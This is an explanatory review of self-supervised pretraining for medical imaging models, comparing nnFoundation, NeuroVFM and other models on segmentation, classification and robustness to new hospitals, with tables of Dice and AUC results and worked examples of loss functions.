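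5. The loss compares the predictions with the true values, and backpropagation updates both parts of the network.

A common choice of loss is the mean squared error over the set M of hidden voxels,

L = (1/|M|) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the true value of voxel i and x̂ᵢ is the predicted one. If three hidden voxels have values of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and the network predicts 0.3, 0.3 and 0.0, the loss is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02. Copying the nearest visible voxel gives a poor prediction when most of the scan is hidden. The network can lower the loss further by learning what normally lies next to what, such as where the edge of the liver runs.

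The transformer repeated this 625,000 times in batches of 96, or about 28 crops for every scan in the collection. The convolutional network used larger blocks and hid 75% of them. Its pretraining took 500 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 12,500 for the transformer. After pretraining, the team discarded the decoder and kept the encoder for fine-tuning.

They chose this method after a trial on 630,000 public scans. Separate teams tuned masked autoencoding, contrastive learning and a version of DINOv2, each with the same computing budget. Masked autoencoding performed best for both transformers and convolutional networks. Enlarging the transformer improved it substantially, but making the convolutional network almost seven times as large improved it only on the two detection tasks.

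### Gains in segmentation

The paper evaluates its models on 108 tasks. They include nine that the team used to develop the models, 29 that outside partners ran on their own data, and nine detection tasks with no rival models. The main comparison with other pretrained models covers 49 tasks: 34 in segmentation, eight in classification, five in finding similar scans and two in writing reports.

On the 34 segmentation datasets, which ranged from 20 to 1,506 scans, the convolutional nnFoundation model beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points on average. None of the seven other pretrained models beat nnU-Net. The best, CT-FM, was pretrained on 148,000 CT scans but scored 3.0 points below nnFoundation, and so about 1.1 below nnU-Net.

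Harsy and colleagues ran the rival models themselves, and most of those models were trained only on CT, which put them at a disadvantage on MRI. But nnFoundation also ranked best on the CT datasets alone. Many of the same researchers built nnU-Net, so they are unlikely to have run that baseline badly. Partners including Siemens Healthineers also compared pretrained and from-scratch versions of the same network on their own scans, without help from the core team. Pretraining still helped overall, though the gain varied more between sites.

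Pretraining was most useful when labels were scarce. With only ten training scans, it added about 3 Dice points on average over six datasets, each tested with three random selections of scans. When fine-tuned for 150 passes instead of 1,000, the pretrained convolutional model kept 99% of its full performance and still beat networks trained from scratch on the full schedule.

In seven out-of-distribution tests, such as outlining brain tumours in African patients, nnFoundation had a mean Dice score of 74.9, compared with 70.4 for models trained from scratch. Most of this 4.5-point lead was also present on in-distribution scans. The from-scratch models kept 87.4% of their in-distribution score, which implies that it was about 80.5, or 3.9 points below nnFoundation's 84.4. Every model in these tests trained for only 150 passes, which probably favoured the pretrained ones, so the lead might be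 smaller with a full schedule. Five of the seven test sets had fewer than 75 scans.

### Fitting a pretrained network to the dataset

A pretrained network normally has a fixed shape, so using one means giving up nnU-Net's main advantage, which is planning the network for each dataset. Harsy and colleagues avoid this by letting nnU-Net plan the network and then adapting the pretrained weights to the plan, without further pretraining. If the plan needs a flat 1 × 3 × 3 filter, the software averages the weights of the pretrained 3 × 3 × 3 filter across slices. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 become a single weight of 0.3. If the new network has more stages than the pretrained one, the extra stages start from random weights. If it has fewer, the software drops the surplus pretrained stages.

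The clearest example is a public set of 281 CT scans of the pancreas and its tumours, in which the voxels are much longer in one direction than in the others. These are the Dice scores:

| Network shape | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56.5 | 61.8 | 5.3 |
| Fitted to the dataset | 63.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| Gain from fitting | 7.2 | 5.2 | |

Fitting the network without pretraining improved results more than pretraining on 2.1 million scans without fitting. Pretraining added 5.3 points to the fixed network but still left it 1.9 points behind nnU-Net, so a study could have found either a gain or a loss depending on which baseline it used. Fitting and pretraining together added 10.5 points, 2 fewer than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because pretraining partly makes up for an unsuitable network shape.

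The team chose this dataset because the effect is unusually large there. Across all 34 segmentation datasets, fitting the pretrained network added 1.2 Dice points on average and matched or improved the score on 27. There is little for the fitting to correct when a scan's voxels are nearly cubic.

### When pretraining made classification worse

On eight classification datasets, pretraining raised the transformer's mean AUC by 8.3 points over training from scratch but lowered the convolutional network's performance, an example of negative transfer. Both networks had learned from the same scans by the same method, so unsuitable source images cannot fully explain the drop.

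Harsy and colleagues blame a mismatch between the pretraining task and the target task. Filling in a missing block requires precise local detail, whereas a diagnosis depends on a summary of the whole scan. A transformer can relate distant blocks in every layer, but a convolutional network combines them only gradually, layer by layer, so its pretrained features may be too local to support a diagnosis.

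Two other results fit this account. CT-FM, a convolutional model pretrained by contrastive learning, had a mean AUC of 0.749, about the same as the nnFoundation transformer's 0.748. In early trials with a small transformer, a two-layer decoder led to better segmentation and a deeper one to better classification, so the details of the reconstruction task affect what the encoder learns. Neither result tests the account directly. CT-FM also differs in its source data, and nobody pretrained the convolutional network on all 2.1 million scans by another method.

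The transformer had the best average rank among the pretrained classifiers, but its lead over the next three was within the margin of error. A hospital should therefore choose its network by task, using the convolutional version for outlines and the transformer for diagnoses.

### What nnFoundation could not separate

The results don't show which property of the collection produced the gain. Harsy and colleagues did not pretrain the final models on smaller or less varied subsets, or on the 1.1 million series they had filtered out. They also did not pretrain on CT alone or MRI alone, so a model pretrained on only one of them might do better on that type of scan. The evaluation had already taken more than 50,000 GPU hours, and each of these tests would have required further pretraining.

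Comparing nnFoundation with competing models doesn't answer the question either, because the models differ in architecture and method as well as data. Some of the tests missing here have been run on brain scans.

### NeuroVFM and routine brain scans

*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, describes NeuroVFM, a specialist model for head and neck scans. It was trained on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes from two decades of routine care at Michigan Medicine, an American hospital system. The dataset is more than twice the size of the nnFoundation collection, which Harsy and colleagues call the largest so far, but covers much less of the body.

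NeuroVFM has 86 million weights and was trained with a variant of masked autoencoding. A teacher network converts the complete scan into features, and the model predicts the features of the hidden blocks instead of their voxel values. It therefore doesn't have to reproduce noise and other fine detail that may be irrelevant to a diagnosis.

The researchers froze NeuroVFM and several other models, trained the same small classifier on each, and tested them on about 50,000 examinations from the following year. The task was to recognise 82 diagnoses on CT and 74 on MRI. NeuroVFM had a mean AUC of 0.927 on CT and 0.925 on MRI.

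| Model | Pretraining data | Points of AUC behind NeuroVFM |
|---|---|---|
| HLIP | Michigan scans with their reports | 0.98 |
| NeuroMAE | Michigan scans | 1.55 |
| DINOv3 | Web images | 2.24 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with captions | 2.88 |
| Prima (MRI only) | Michigan MRI scans with their reports | 3.87 |

NeuroMAE is the most informative comparison because it has the same network, scans and training schedule as NeuroVFM but uses ordinary masked autoencoding. It led DINOv3 by only about 0.7 points, although it was trained on millions of scans from the hospitals that supplied the test data. Predicting features instead of voxels, as NeuroVFM does, added twice as much. Testing with frozen weights may understate NeuroMAE's performance, because features from masked autoencoding tend to need fine-tuning to work well.

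Pretraining on all of the Michigan scans rather than 5% of them (about 260,000) raised the AUC by 7 to 10 points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The full model beat DINOv3 by only 2.2 points, so a version pretrained on 5% would probably have done worse than DINOv3. A hospital with a small archive may therefore be better off with a general model than with its own brain model.

The researchers also tested the effect of mixing scan types, a test missing for nnFoundation. With the same number of updates, a model pretrained on CT and MRI together did no worse than separate models for each, at least within one part of the body.

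NeuroVFM did well on some tasks with scans from outside Michigan. A classifier for Alzheimer's disease using NeuroVFM's features, trained on one research collection, reached an AUC of 0.935 on a second and 0.881 on a third. With HLIP's features, the scores were 0.762 and 0.691. But HLIP was better on most tasks in a small set of head CTs, where the labels closely matched the wording of radiology reports.

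In January 2026, the team tested NeuroVFM on a full week of examinations, 1,155 in all, without using the results in patients' care. They connected it to a language model that wrote reports, and clinicians judged from the reports whether each case was urgent. The balanced accuracy was 92.6%, against 71.2% with reports from GPT-5, a general model from 2025. The language model had trained on Michigan's own reports and GPT-5 had not, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the image pretraining alone. The NeuroVFM reports missed 21 of the 155 urgent cases.

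### Are routine scans better than curated ones?

The NeuroVFM paper argues for pretraining on routine scans without selecting them. The team removed little beyond corrupted files and files that were not images, about 12% of the examinations they found. Harsy and colleagues removed about a third of their image series. Neither team pretrained the same model on both filtered and unfiltered scans to isolate the effect of filtering. NeuroVFM's comparisons with other models don't isolate it either, because HLIP, NeuroMAE and Prima were trained on scans from the same hospital system, and DINOv3 and BiomedCLIP were not trained on a research collection of brain scans.

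Later work shows that a larger collection of routine scans does not always produce a better model. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) introduced Neuro-JEPA, which was pretrained on 1.55 million scans of three common MRI types. It consistently outperformed NeuroVFM across three health systems and twelve public datasets, with less than a third as much pretraining data. Its developers credit the pretraining method. Using only three types of MRI could also have helped, particularly on tests that used the same types.

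Far fewer public research scans are available. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) describes Neuro-SimCLR, a convolutional model pretrained on 44,958 brain scans from 11 public datasets. NeuroVFM's source is more than 100 times as large, but the two models also differ in architecture and method, so we can't tell from their scores whether routine scans are better.

Collections of routine scans are still growing. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) used 10 million scans from Michigan Medicine, and its image encoder beat HLIP and BiomedCLIP on three public benchmarks. Researchers could test curation fairly with only a small part of such a collection by pretraining two copies of the same network, one on a random sample and the other on an equal number of selected scans.

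## Do widely pretrained models hold up better at a new hospital?

Almost every model becomes less accurate on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. In a November 2026 comparison, a fine-tuned general model and networks trained from scratch did about equally well on familiar images, but the general model did better on every outside collection. Studies disagree about whether medical pretraining limits this loss of accuracy better than general pretraining does. Medical models usually have a large advantage when developers freeze the pretrained weights, but full fine-tuning removes much of it.

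### What changes from one hospital to the next

Scanners and their settings change the brightness, sharpness and noise of an image. Patients differ in age, sex and ancestry, so even healthy anatomy can differ from anything in the training set.

How common a disease is at a site affects how often a model's alarms are correct, even when the images look the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. At a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 450 diseased patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. At a screening centre where only 50 of 1,000 people have the disease, it flags 45 diseased people and 95 healthy ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. The AUC is the same in both places, unless the screening centre also sees milder cases that are harder to recognise.

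Labels differ too, because experts follow different rules. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained models on adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's. They counted a disease as present in an adult training image if any of three radiologists had reported it, but only one radiologist had read each child's X-ray. A model can score lower in such a test just because the two sets of images were labelled by different standards for what counts as diseased.

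### A high score is not the same as a small drop

Inácio and colleagues report both the score after the shift and the drop from the original score, because the two can rank models differently. A model that guessed at random, for example, would score poorly but not drop at all. After full fine-tuning, the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO had an AUC of 0.932 on adults and 0.788 on children, while the general model CLIP had 0.817 and 0.685. CLIP dropped less, by 0.132 against 0.144, but RAD-DINO still scored 0.103 higher on children.

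The size of a drop also depends on how far above guessing a model started. CLIP scored 0.317 above the guessing level of 0.5 on adults and 0.185 above it on children, so it kept 58% of its margin. RAD-DINO's margin fell from 0.432 to 0.288, which is 67% of the original, so by this measure CLIP lost more. A hospital choosing between models should therefore compare their scores on its own patients. The drop is mainly useful for finding out what went wrong.

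### A general model against two U-Nets

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared pretraining with training from scratch on three outlining tasks: polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound, and skin lesions in magnified photographs. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, DINOv2-Small (22.1 million parameters), with LoRA, training about 590,000 parameters, and added an output layer of 385 parameters. They also trained two U-Nets from scratch using nnU-Net's training recipe, a plain one and a residual one, which has extra connections that skip over layers. Each U-Net had about 8 million parameters.

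The training sets contained 1,305 polyp images, 479 breast images and 2,075 skin images. Kutlusan and Li chose all settings using held-out images from the same sources, so the outside test sets did not influence any choice. The table gives Dice scores.

| Test set | Images | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution** | | | | |
| Polyps, Kvasir | 100 | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.888 |
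| Polyps, CVC-ClinicDB | 62 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.868 |
| Breast, BUSI | 54 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| **Out-of-distribution** | | | | |
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | 380 | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| Polyps, ETIS | 196 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.698 |
| Polyps, CVC-T | 60 | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| Breast, BrEaST | 252 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Breast, BUS-UCLM | 260 | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.705 |
| Skin, ISIC 2016 | 269 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
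| Skin, ISIC 2017 | 172 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.872 |
| Skin, PH2 | 200 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.925 |

The plain U-Net and DINOv2 scored about the same on the in-distribution polyp images, with means of 0.880 and 0.878. Both U-Nets beat DINOv2 on the in-distribution breast images, although Kutlusan and Li had also used those 54 images to decide when to stop training. DINOv2 beat both U-Nets on all eight out-of-distribution sets, by 0.008 to 0.107.

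Some of these leads are too small to trust. When Kutlusan and Li repeated one polyp training run with the same random seed, the out-of-distribution scores differed by up to 0.013. Two of DINOv2's 16 leads are smaller than that, both over the plain U-Net on skin. The other 14 are not independent of each other, because one trained DINOv2 model produced all the polyp scores and another produced all the breast scores. A single lucky run could therefore have raised several scores at once. The skin evidence is the weakest because two of its three test sets came from the same archive as the training images. On the third, PH2, DINOv2 led the plain U-Net by only 0.008.

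All 60 images in the CVC-T polyp test set match images in CVC-ColonDB pixel for pixel, so researchers who use this standard group of polyp tests count them twice. Comparing the files does not reveal the overlap, because none of the copies is identical byte for byte. Leaving out CVC-T raises DINOv2's mean lead over the plain U-Net on the outside polyp tests from 0.041 to 0.049.

The breast training collection had a similar fault, as 114 of its 647 images with lesions were near-copies of others. Kutlusan and Li inspected four groups of copies and found the same scans with two different expert outlines. They removed the copies before training.

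### How much of the lead comes from pretraining?

Weak baselines do not explain the result. Kutlusan and Li's plain U-Net scored 0.738 on CVC-ColonDB, compared with 0.512 for an earlier published U-Net of similar design. They attribute almost all of this gain to the nnU-Net training recipe. The gain is about seven times DINOv2's lead on the same test, so a team could lose far more by training a U-Net badly than by skipping pretraining.

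The comparison shows less clearly what in DINOv2 helped. Kutlusan and Li did not train the same transformer from random weights or start a U-Net from pretrained ones, so their results cannot fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. The results also leave open whether a model pretrained on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset, would have done as well.

Much of DINOv2's advantage over the plain U-Net came from marking fewer pixels of healthy tissue as lesion. On outside breast images, its precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to the lesion, was 0.084 higher. Its sensitivity, the share of the lesion that it marked, was 0.047 higher. On polyps, its precision was 0.047 higher and its sensitivity 0.011 higher.

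Kutlusan and Li also retrained the models on parts of each training set. The table shows DINOv2's lead over the residual U-Net in Dice score. Negative numbers mean the U-Net was ahead.

| Training images | In-distribution lead | Out-of-distribution lead |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps, 130 | 0.101 | 0.191 |
| Polyps, 326 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Polyps, 652 | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Polyps, 1,305 | 0.006 | 0.066 |
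| Breast, 119 | 0.004 | 0.104 |
| Breast, 239 | −0.003 | 0.070 |
| Breast, 479 | −0.021 | 0.087 |

With more polyp images, the U-Net caught up with the pretrained model in distribution and closed about two-thirds of the gap out of distribution. On breast images, it had already caught up in distribution with 119 images, but training on four times as many barely reduced the gap on other hospitals' scans. The breast team could not have detected that gap with an in-distribution test. With nnFoundation, by contrast, most of the lead on outside scans also appeared in distribution.

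Overfitting was another possible cause, so Kutlusan and Li tried to reduce it in the residual U-Net trained on 326 polyp images. A network a quarter of the size did worse. Heavier augmentation raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.057, more than any other change, but the U-Net still scored 0.103 below DINOv2. They used that augmentation for all the main results.

The images alone were not enough to predict which test sets would be difficult. By a standard distance measure computed from DINOv2's features, CVC-T was the polyp set farthest from the training images, but every model scored higher on it than on the other two outside sets. A hospital that wants to know how well a model will work on its scans still needs to label some of them.

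### Missed polyps and coarse outlines

Every image showed a polyp, but DINOv2 marked nothing on 13 of them, including ten in CVC-ColonDB. The residual U-Net left four images blank, and the plain U-Net left none. After training on only 130 images, DINOv2 left 96 images blank in CVC-ColonDB and ETIS, while the residual U-Net left one, even though DINOv2 had a much higher average Dice score.

The missed polyps were mostly small. Kutlusan and Li adapted DINOv2 in seven ways, and at least one of the adapted models left 94 images in those two sets blank. In half of these images, the polyp covered less than 0.9% of the picture. The plain U-Net also did poorly on them, with a mean Dice score of 0.37.

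DINOv2 failed least often overall, with a Dice score below 0.1 on 48 outside polyp images, compared with 54 for the plain U-Net and 69 for the residual one. But for a doctor searching for polyps, a rough mark in the right place is more useful than no mark, so the higher average does not show which model is safer.

DINOv2's outlines were also coarser on the in-distribution CVC-ClinicDB images. Kutlusan and Li measured how much of the predicted and reference outlines lay within about two pixels of each other, and DINOv2 scored 0.653 to the residual U-Net's 0.791. On the outside sets, a U-Net was more precise on four of the five polyp and breast sets. DINOv2 was more precise on the fifth, CVC-T, and on all three skin sets.

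Image resolution probably explains both weaknesses. DINOv2 divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, so a polyp that fills 1% of it covers only two or three. The skin images were 392 pixels wide and gave 784 patches. When Kutlusan and Li reduced them to 224 pixels, the residual U-Net drew the more precise outlines on all three sets. The length of training also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, but a team that needs exact outlines or has to detect small lesions should use the highest practical resolution.

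### Medical models at a second hospital

*Comparing Foundation Models for Medical Images* (Utseth, Vedal and colleagues, 2026) tested general and medical pretrained models on recognising which view of the heart an ultrasound image showed. Models whose pretraining was closer to the task did best with few labelled images, but the more general models did better on difficult out-of-distribution cases. A smaller, faster ResNet trained for the task was competitive on typical images when it had enough labels.

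On chest X-rays, by contrast, medical models did better than general ones at a new hospital. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) froze 15 pretrained models and trained a simple classifier on each one's features, using 191,229 X-rays from CheXpert. They tested the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital. The medical models had a mean AUC of 0.717 there, and the general ones 0.540, barely better than guessing.

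The general models were already behind on CheXpert, where the six of them averaged 0.712 and the medical models averaged between 0.77 and 0.79, depending on whether models for skin and eyes are included. The gap grew from 6–8 points at this first hospital to almost 18 at the second. MedSigLIP and MedGemma, two broad medical models, each lost only about 4% of their original AUC. But LLaVA-Med, another broad medical model, fell to 0.504, so medical pretraining did not guarantee that a model would hold up at the second hospital.

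The comparison favoured the medical models in several ways. Two of them, BioViL and CheXzero, were pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, so they had already seen data from the second hospital. Lin and colleagues describe the training data of some other medical models only in general terms, and it may also overlap with MIMIC-CXR. Four of the medical models also used larger images, between 320 and 480 pixels wide, while all the general models used images 224 pixels wide.

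Freezing the models probably mattered more. When Mustafa and colleagues fully fine-tuned general models on CheXpert, the AUC fell by only 0.5 to 3.7 points at a different hospital. They tested five conditions instead of 14, so the scores are not directly comparable, but their models still did far better than chance. Lin and colleagues also adapted their models with LoRA, which changed much of the overall reliability ranking. BiomedCLIP fell from fourth place to thirteenth, and LLaVA-Med rose from eleventh to fourth.

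### From adults to children

The October 2026 test by Inácio and colleagues directly shows the effect of freezing. They trained eight pretrained models on 11,894 adult X-rays to recognise four kinds of disease or the absence of any finding. They used no children's X-rays for training or choosing settings, and repeated every run three times. Each cell gives the mean AUC on adults, then on children.

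| Model | Pretraining images | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Photographs | 0.776 → 0.561 | 0.884 → 0.664 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Photographs | 0.744 → 0.468 | 0.754 → 0.508 |
| CLIP | Web images with text | 0.732 → 0.530 | 0.817 → 0.685 |
| DINOv2 | Web photographs | 0.834 → 0.572 | 0.847 → 0.711 |
| BiomedCLIP | Many medical types | 0.854 → 0.750 | 0.860 → 0.718 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images with text | 0.920 → 0.793 | 0.924 → 0.765 |
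| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays with reports | 0.807 → 0.392 | 0.879 → 0.682 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.923 → 0.792 | 0.932 → 0.788 |

Every model lost more than 10 points. When frozen, the four general models averaged 0.533 on children, close to the 0.540 that Lin and colleagues found for general models after a change of hospital. Full fine-tuning raised the four models' average to 0.642. The medical models averaged 0.682 when frozen and 0.738 when fine-tuned, so their lead shrank from 15 points to about 10.

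DINOv2 and RAD-DINO are the best pair to compare because they have the same architecture and size and, unlike in the test by Li and colleagues, both used images 224 pixels wide. With both models frozen, RAD-DINO led by 9 points on adults and 22 on children. After full fine-tuning, it led by about 8 on both. Fine-tuning removed DINOv2's extra loss on children but left RAD-DINO with most of its lead on adults. Pretraining on X-rays may not account for all of that lead, because other details of the models' pretraining also differ.

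One medically pretrained model failed badly on children. Frozen BioViL-T had an AUC of 0.392, which means it tended to rank healthy and diseased cases the wrong way round. It was the only one of the four medical models with a convolutional network, but Inácio and colleagues did not test whether this caused the failure.

The test cannot show how much of the loss came from age, because the two collections also differ in labels, imaging and disease mix. Some diseases were rare among the children, so their AUCs are unreliable. Fixed thresholds made the practical loss larger. When any score above 0.5 counted as a positive, fine-tuned RAD-DINO's mean F1-score fell from 0.649 on adults to 0.245 on children.

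### Why do the studies disagree?

Freezing explains much of the difference in the size of the medical advantage, and a fetal ultrasound study supports this. In *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, Barrientos, Du and Dvornek (2026) trained seven models on 7,129 Spanish images to recognise which part of the body a scan showed. They then tested the models on other Spanish patients and on 450 images from an African population. Each cell gives the F1-score for Spain, then for Africa.

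| Model | Pretraining images | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FetalCLIP | 208,000 fetal ultrasound, with captions | 0.926 → 0.973 | 0.727 → 0.550 |
| USFM | 2.2 million ultrasound | 0.899 → 0.782 | 0.948 → 0.952 |
| MOFO | 7,000 ultrasound | 0.449 → 0.529 | 0.905 → 0.847 |
| UltraSAM | 280,000 ultrasound | 0.111 → 0.130 | 0.625 → 0.602 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet photographs | 0.795 → 0.559 | 0.937 → 0.920 |
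| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.732 → 0.475 | 0.940 → 0.902 |
| DINOv3 | Web images | 0.761 → 0.450 | 0.606 → 0.530 |

With frozen features, FetalCLIP beat the best general model by 41 points on the African images. With full fine-tuning, the best ultrasound model, USFM, led EfficientNetV2 by only 3 points. The ultrasound models' frozen features also varied greatly in performance. MOFO and UltraSAM, both trained to draw outlines, did worse than ordinary ImageNet networks on the Spanish images.

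The fine-tuned scores of DINOv3 and FetalCLIP probably understate what those models can do. Barrientos and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every model, ten times the rate that Inácio and colleagues chose for transformers, which may have damaged the pretrained features. The F1-score of the frozen DINOv3 also understates its performance. The model's AUC on the African images was still 0.913, so it separated the body parts fairly well, and much of the loss in F1-score came from where the classifier set the boundaries between them.

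FetalCLIP scored higher on the African test than on the Spanish one, but the African test was easier because its classes were fewer and clearer. It had four classes, all standard views, while the Spanish test had six, including "other". The higher score therefore does not show that FetalCLIP worked better on African patients, and the easier task could be hiding a loss caused by the new population.

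Utseth and colleagues found that general models did better outside the training distribution. Freezing does not explain this, since some of their general models also did well with frozen weights, but the choice of test cases might. They describe their outside cases as difficult, whereas the African images were standard views from new patients. A specialist model pretrained mostly on typical scans could do well on typical scans anywhere but gain little on unusual ones. Neither study tested this idea, and a fair test would need both typical and unusual cases from the same new hospital.

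### Shortcuts planted on purpose

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned a shortcut at the old one, such as chest tubes in pneumothorax X-rays or hospital signatures in tissue slides. Natural shortcuts like these are hard to measure, so *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) added artificial ones and compared ImageNet and RadImageNet weights in convolutional networks.

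They grouped possible shortcuts by origin. Some come from the patient, such as sex or anatomy, and others from the surroundings, such as a label on the image or the noise of a scanner. They tested four:

- a small tag with letters in the corner of the image
- denoising, a slight smoothing that scanner software often applies
- Poisson noise, the random grain of a low-dose scan
- the patient's sex

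The smoothing and noise were too slight to see. For the first three, the task was to recognise a lung mass or nodule, with only 248 X-rays or 500 CT slices for training. The researchers added the shortcut to between none and all of the diseased training images. They then tested each model twice, once on data with the same pattern as the training data and once on data where every healthy image had the shortcut and no diseased image did.

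The ImageNet and RadImageNet models scored about the same in distribution, but the RadImageNet models did better on the reversed test. With the tag on CT slices, the ImageNet model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the shortcut became more common in training, while the RadImageNet model's fell to 0.22. An AUC of 0.02 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. With denoising, the ImageNet model's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01, and the RadImageNet model's fell only from 0.83 to 0.60.

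On chest X-rays, models pretrained on RadImageNet were also more robust when the confounder was the tag, denoising or sex. The difference was smaller for sex, the most realistic of the four confounders, but still statistically significant. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help a network recognise some ImageNet classes, such as keyboards, whereas in RadImageNet they appear on images of every class and so don't help tell the classes apart. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing images with letters from ImageNet.

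Noise in X-rays was the exception, as both models relied on it heavily. They relied on it less when all the images contained noise and only its level differed between healthy and diseased cases. In an X-ray, Poisson noise changes each pixel independently, but in a CT slice it forms streaks. RadImageNet contains many CT slices and no X-rays, so features learned from it may resist only the kinds of noise found in its images. Medical pretraining therefore does not protect against every shortcut in an unfamiliar type of scan.

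Training from scratch did not make models more robust to shortcuts. On X-rays, these models seemed unaffected only because they tended to call every image healthy. On CT, where half the images showed disease, their performance dropped about as much as that of the ImageNet models.

The reversed test is much harsher than a real change of hospital, where the link between a shortcut and the label would more often disappear than reverse. The scores show which pretrained weights make a model more prone to shortcuts, but not how much accuracy it would lose at a new hospital. The four networks Juodelyte and colleagues tested were all convolutional, so the results may not apply to transformers such as DINOv2.

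### Fine detail and broad patterns

Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, offer an explanation for noise and denoising based on image frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low frequencies are broad waves, such as a gradual brightening across a lung, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as edges and grain. The strength of an image at frequency ω is

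P(ω) = ∫ |F(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ,

where F is the image's Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each wave, and φ is the wave's direction, running through a full circle. P(ω) therefore adds up all waves of the same fineness, whichever way they run.

The researchers measured which frequencies each model responds to most by applying this formula to a map of how strongly each pixel affects the model's loss. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet responded mainly to middle and high frequencies, while one pretrained on RadImageNet responded mainly to low frequencies. The difference largely persisted after fine-tuning on CT and knee MRI. Noise and denoising mostly change middle and high frequencies, so the ImageNet model was already sensitive to the frequencies that contained the shortcut.

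Lu and colleagues then changed the source images to test the explanation. They pretrained a new model on ImageNet with the fine detail removed, and it did as well as the RadImageNet model or better on the reversed tests. They also altered RadImageNet so that all frequencies had equal strength, and the model pretrained on those images began to rely on the shortcuts. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the models in each pair were pretrained on versions of the same collection.

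In the ImageNet experiment, the researchers also merged the 1,000 classes into three, because many classes look alike without fine detail. The coarser labels may have contributed to the result. Removing fine detail could also lower accuracy for diseases that appear as fine patterns. The explanation does not yet cover shortcuts such as sex or markers, which Lu and colleagues left for later work. They also did not test it on X-rays, where pretraining on RadImageNet had not protected models from noise.

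## Does a second round of pretraining on medical images help?

Many developers pretrain first on photographs, for their variety, and then on medical images, which are closer to the clinical data. *DINO-MX* (2025) notes that a large share of recent medical models still start from weights learned on photographs. The second round usually helps. It has raised the AUC of fine-tuned classifiers by up to 8.5 points on tissue slides from a new hospital, but by only 0 to 3 points on chest X-rays.

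### How the three stages work

The first stage trains a network on photographs or web images. The second continues training from those weights on medical images similar to those in the clinical task. These images need no expert labels, or only loose ones such as captions and radiology reports. The third is ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled clinical dataset.

A second round of pretraining lets a hospital use unlabelled scans that would otherwise go unused, and an archive may hold hundreds of thousands of them. It can adapt the network to grey images and slight changes in texture before the network is fine-tuned on the scarce labelled scans. If it changes the weights only moderately, the network should also keep many of the shapes and textures it learned from photographs.

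A second round of pretraining can also erase features learned in the first, a problem known as forgetting. When the training data contain only X-rays, the optimiser makes any change that lowers the loss on X-rays, even one that ruins a feature for colour. This may not matter if the model will only be used on X-rays, but it matters more if the clinical task needs the lost feature or people also want to use the model for other things.

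One remedy is replay, which means mixing the original images into the second stage. If medical images make up a share w of the mixture, the average loss is

L = (1 − w) · L_general + w · L_medical.

Suppose w is 0.02 and a change in the weights would lower the medical loss by 0.10 but raise the general loss by 0.01. The average loss would rise by 0.98 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0078, so training with replay would tend to avoid the change, while training without it would tend to make the change. The drawback of replay is that most of the computation goes on images the network has already learned from.

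### Early results on skin photographs and chest X-rays

Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, tested the recipe on two tasks. One was to recognise 26 skin conditions, plus an "other" class, in ordinary camera photographs. The other was to recognise five conditions on CheXpert X-rays. They used contrastive learning for both rounds of pretraining. For an altered copy i of an image and its partner j, the loss is

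ℓ = −log[ exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two copies' features, with a maximum of 1, and the sum covers every copy in the batch except i itself. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A batch of two images gives four copies. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to the other two copies gives a loss of 0.34. If the partner scores only 0.1 as well, the loss is 1.10.

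The researchers tuned the fine-tuning settings for every starting point and tested each final model five or ten times. The table gives accuracy for skin images and mean AUC for X-rays. All the ImageNet weights here come from self-supervised learning.

| Network | Skin: ImageNet | Skin: medical only | Skin: both | X-ray: ImageNet | X-ray: medical only | X-ray: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 63.7% | 63.4% | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.767 |
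| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 0.768 | 0.767 | 0.769 |
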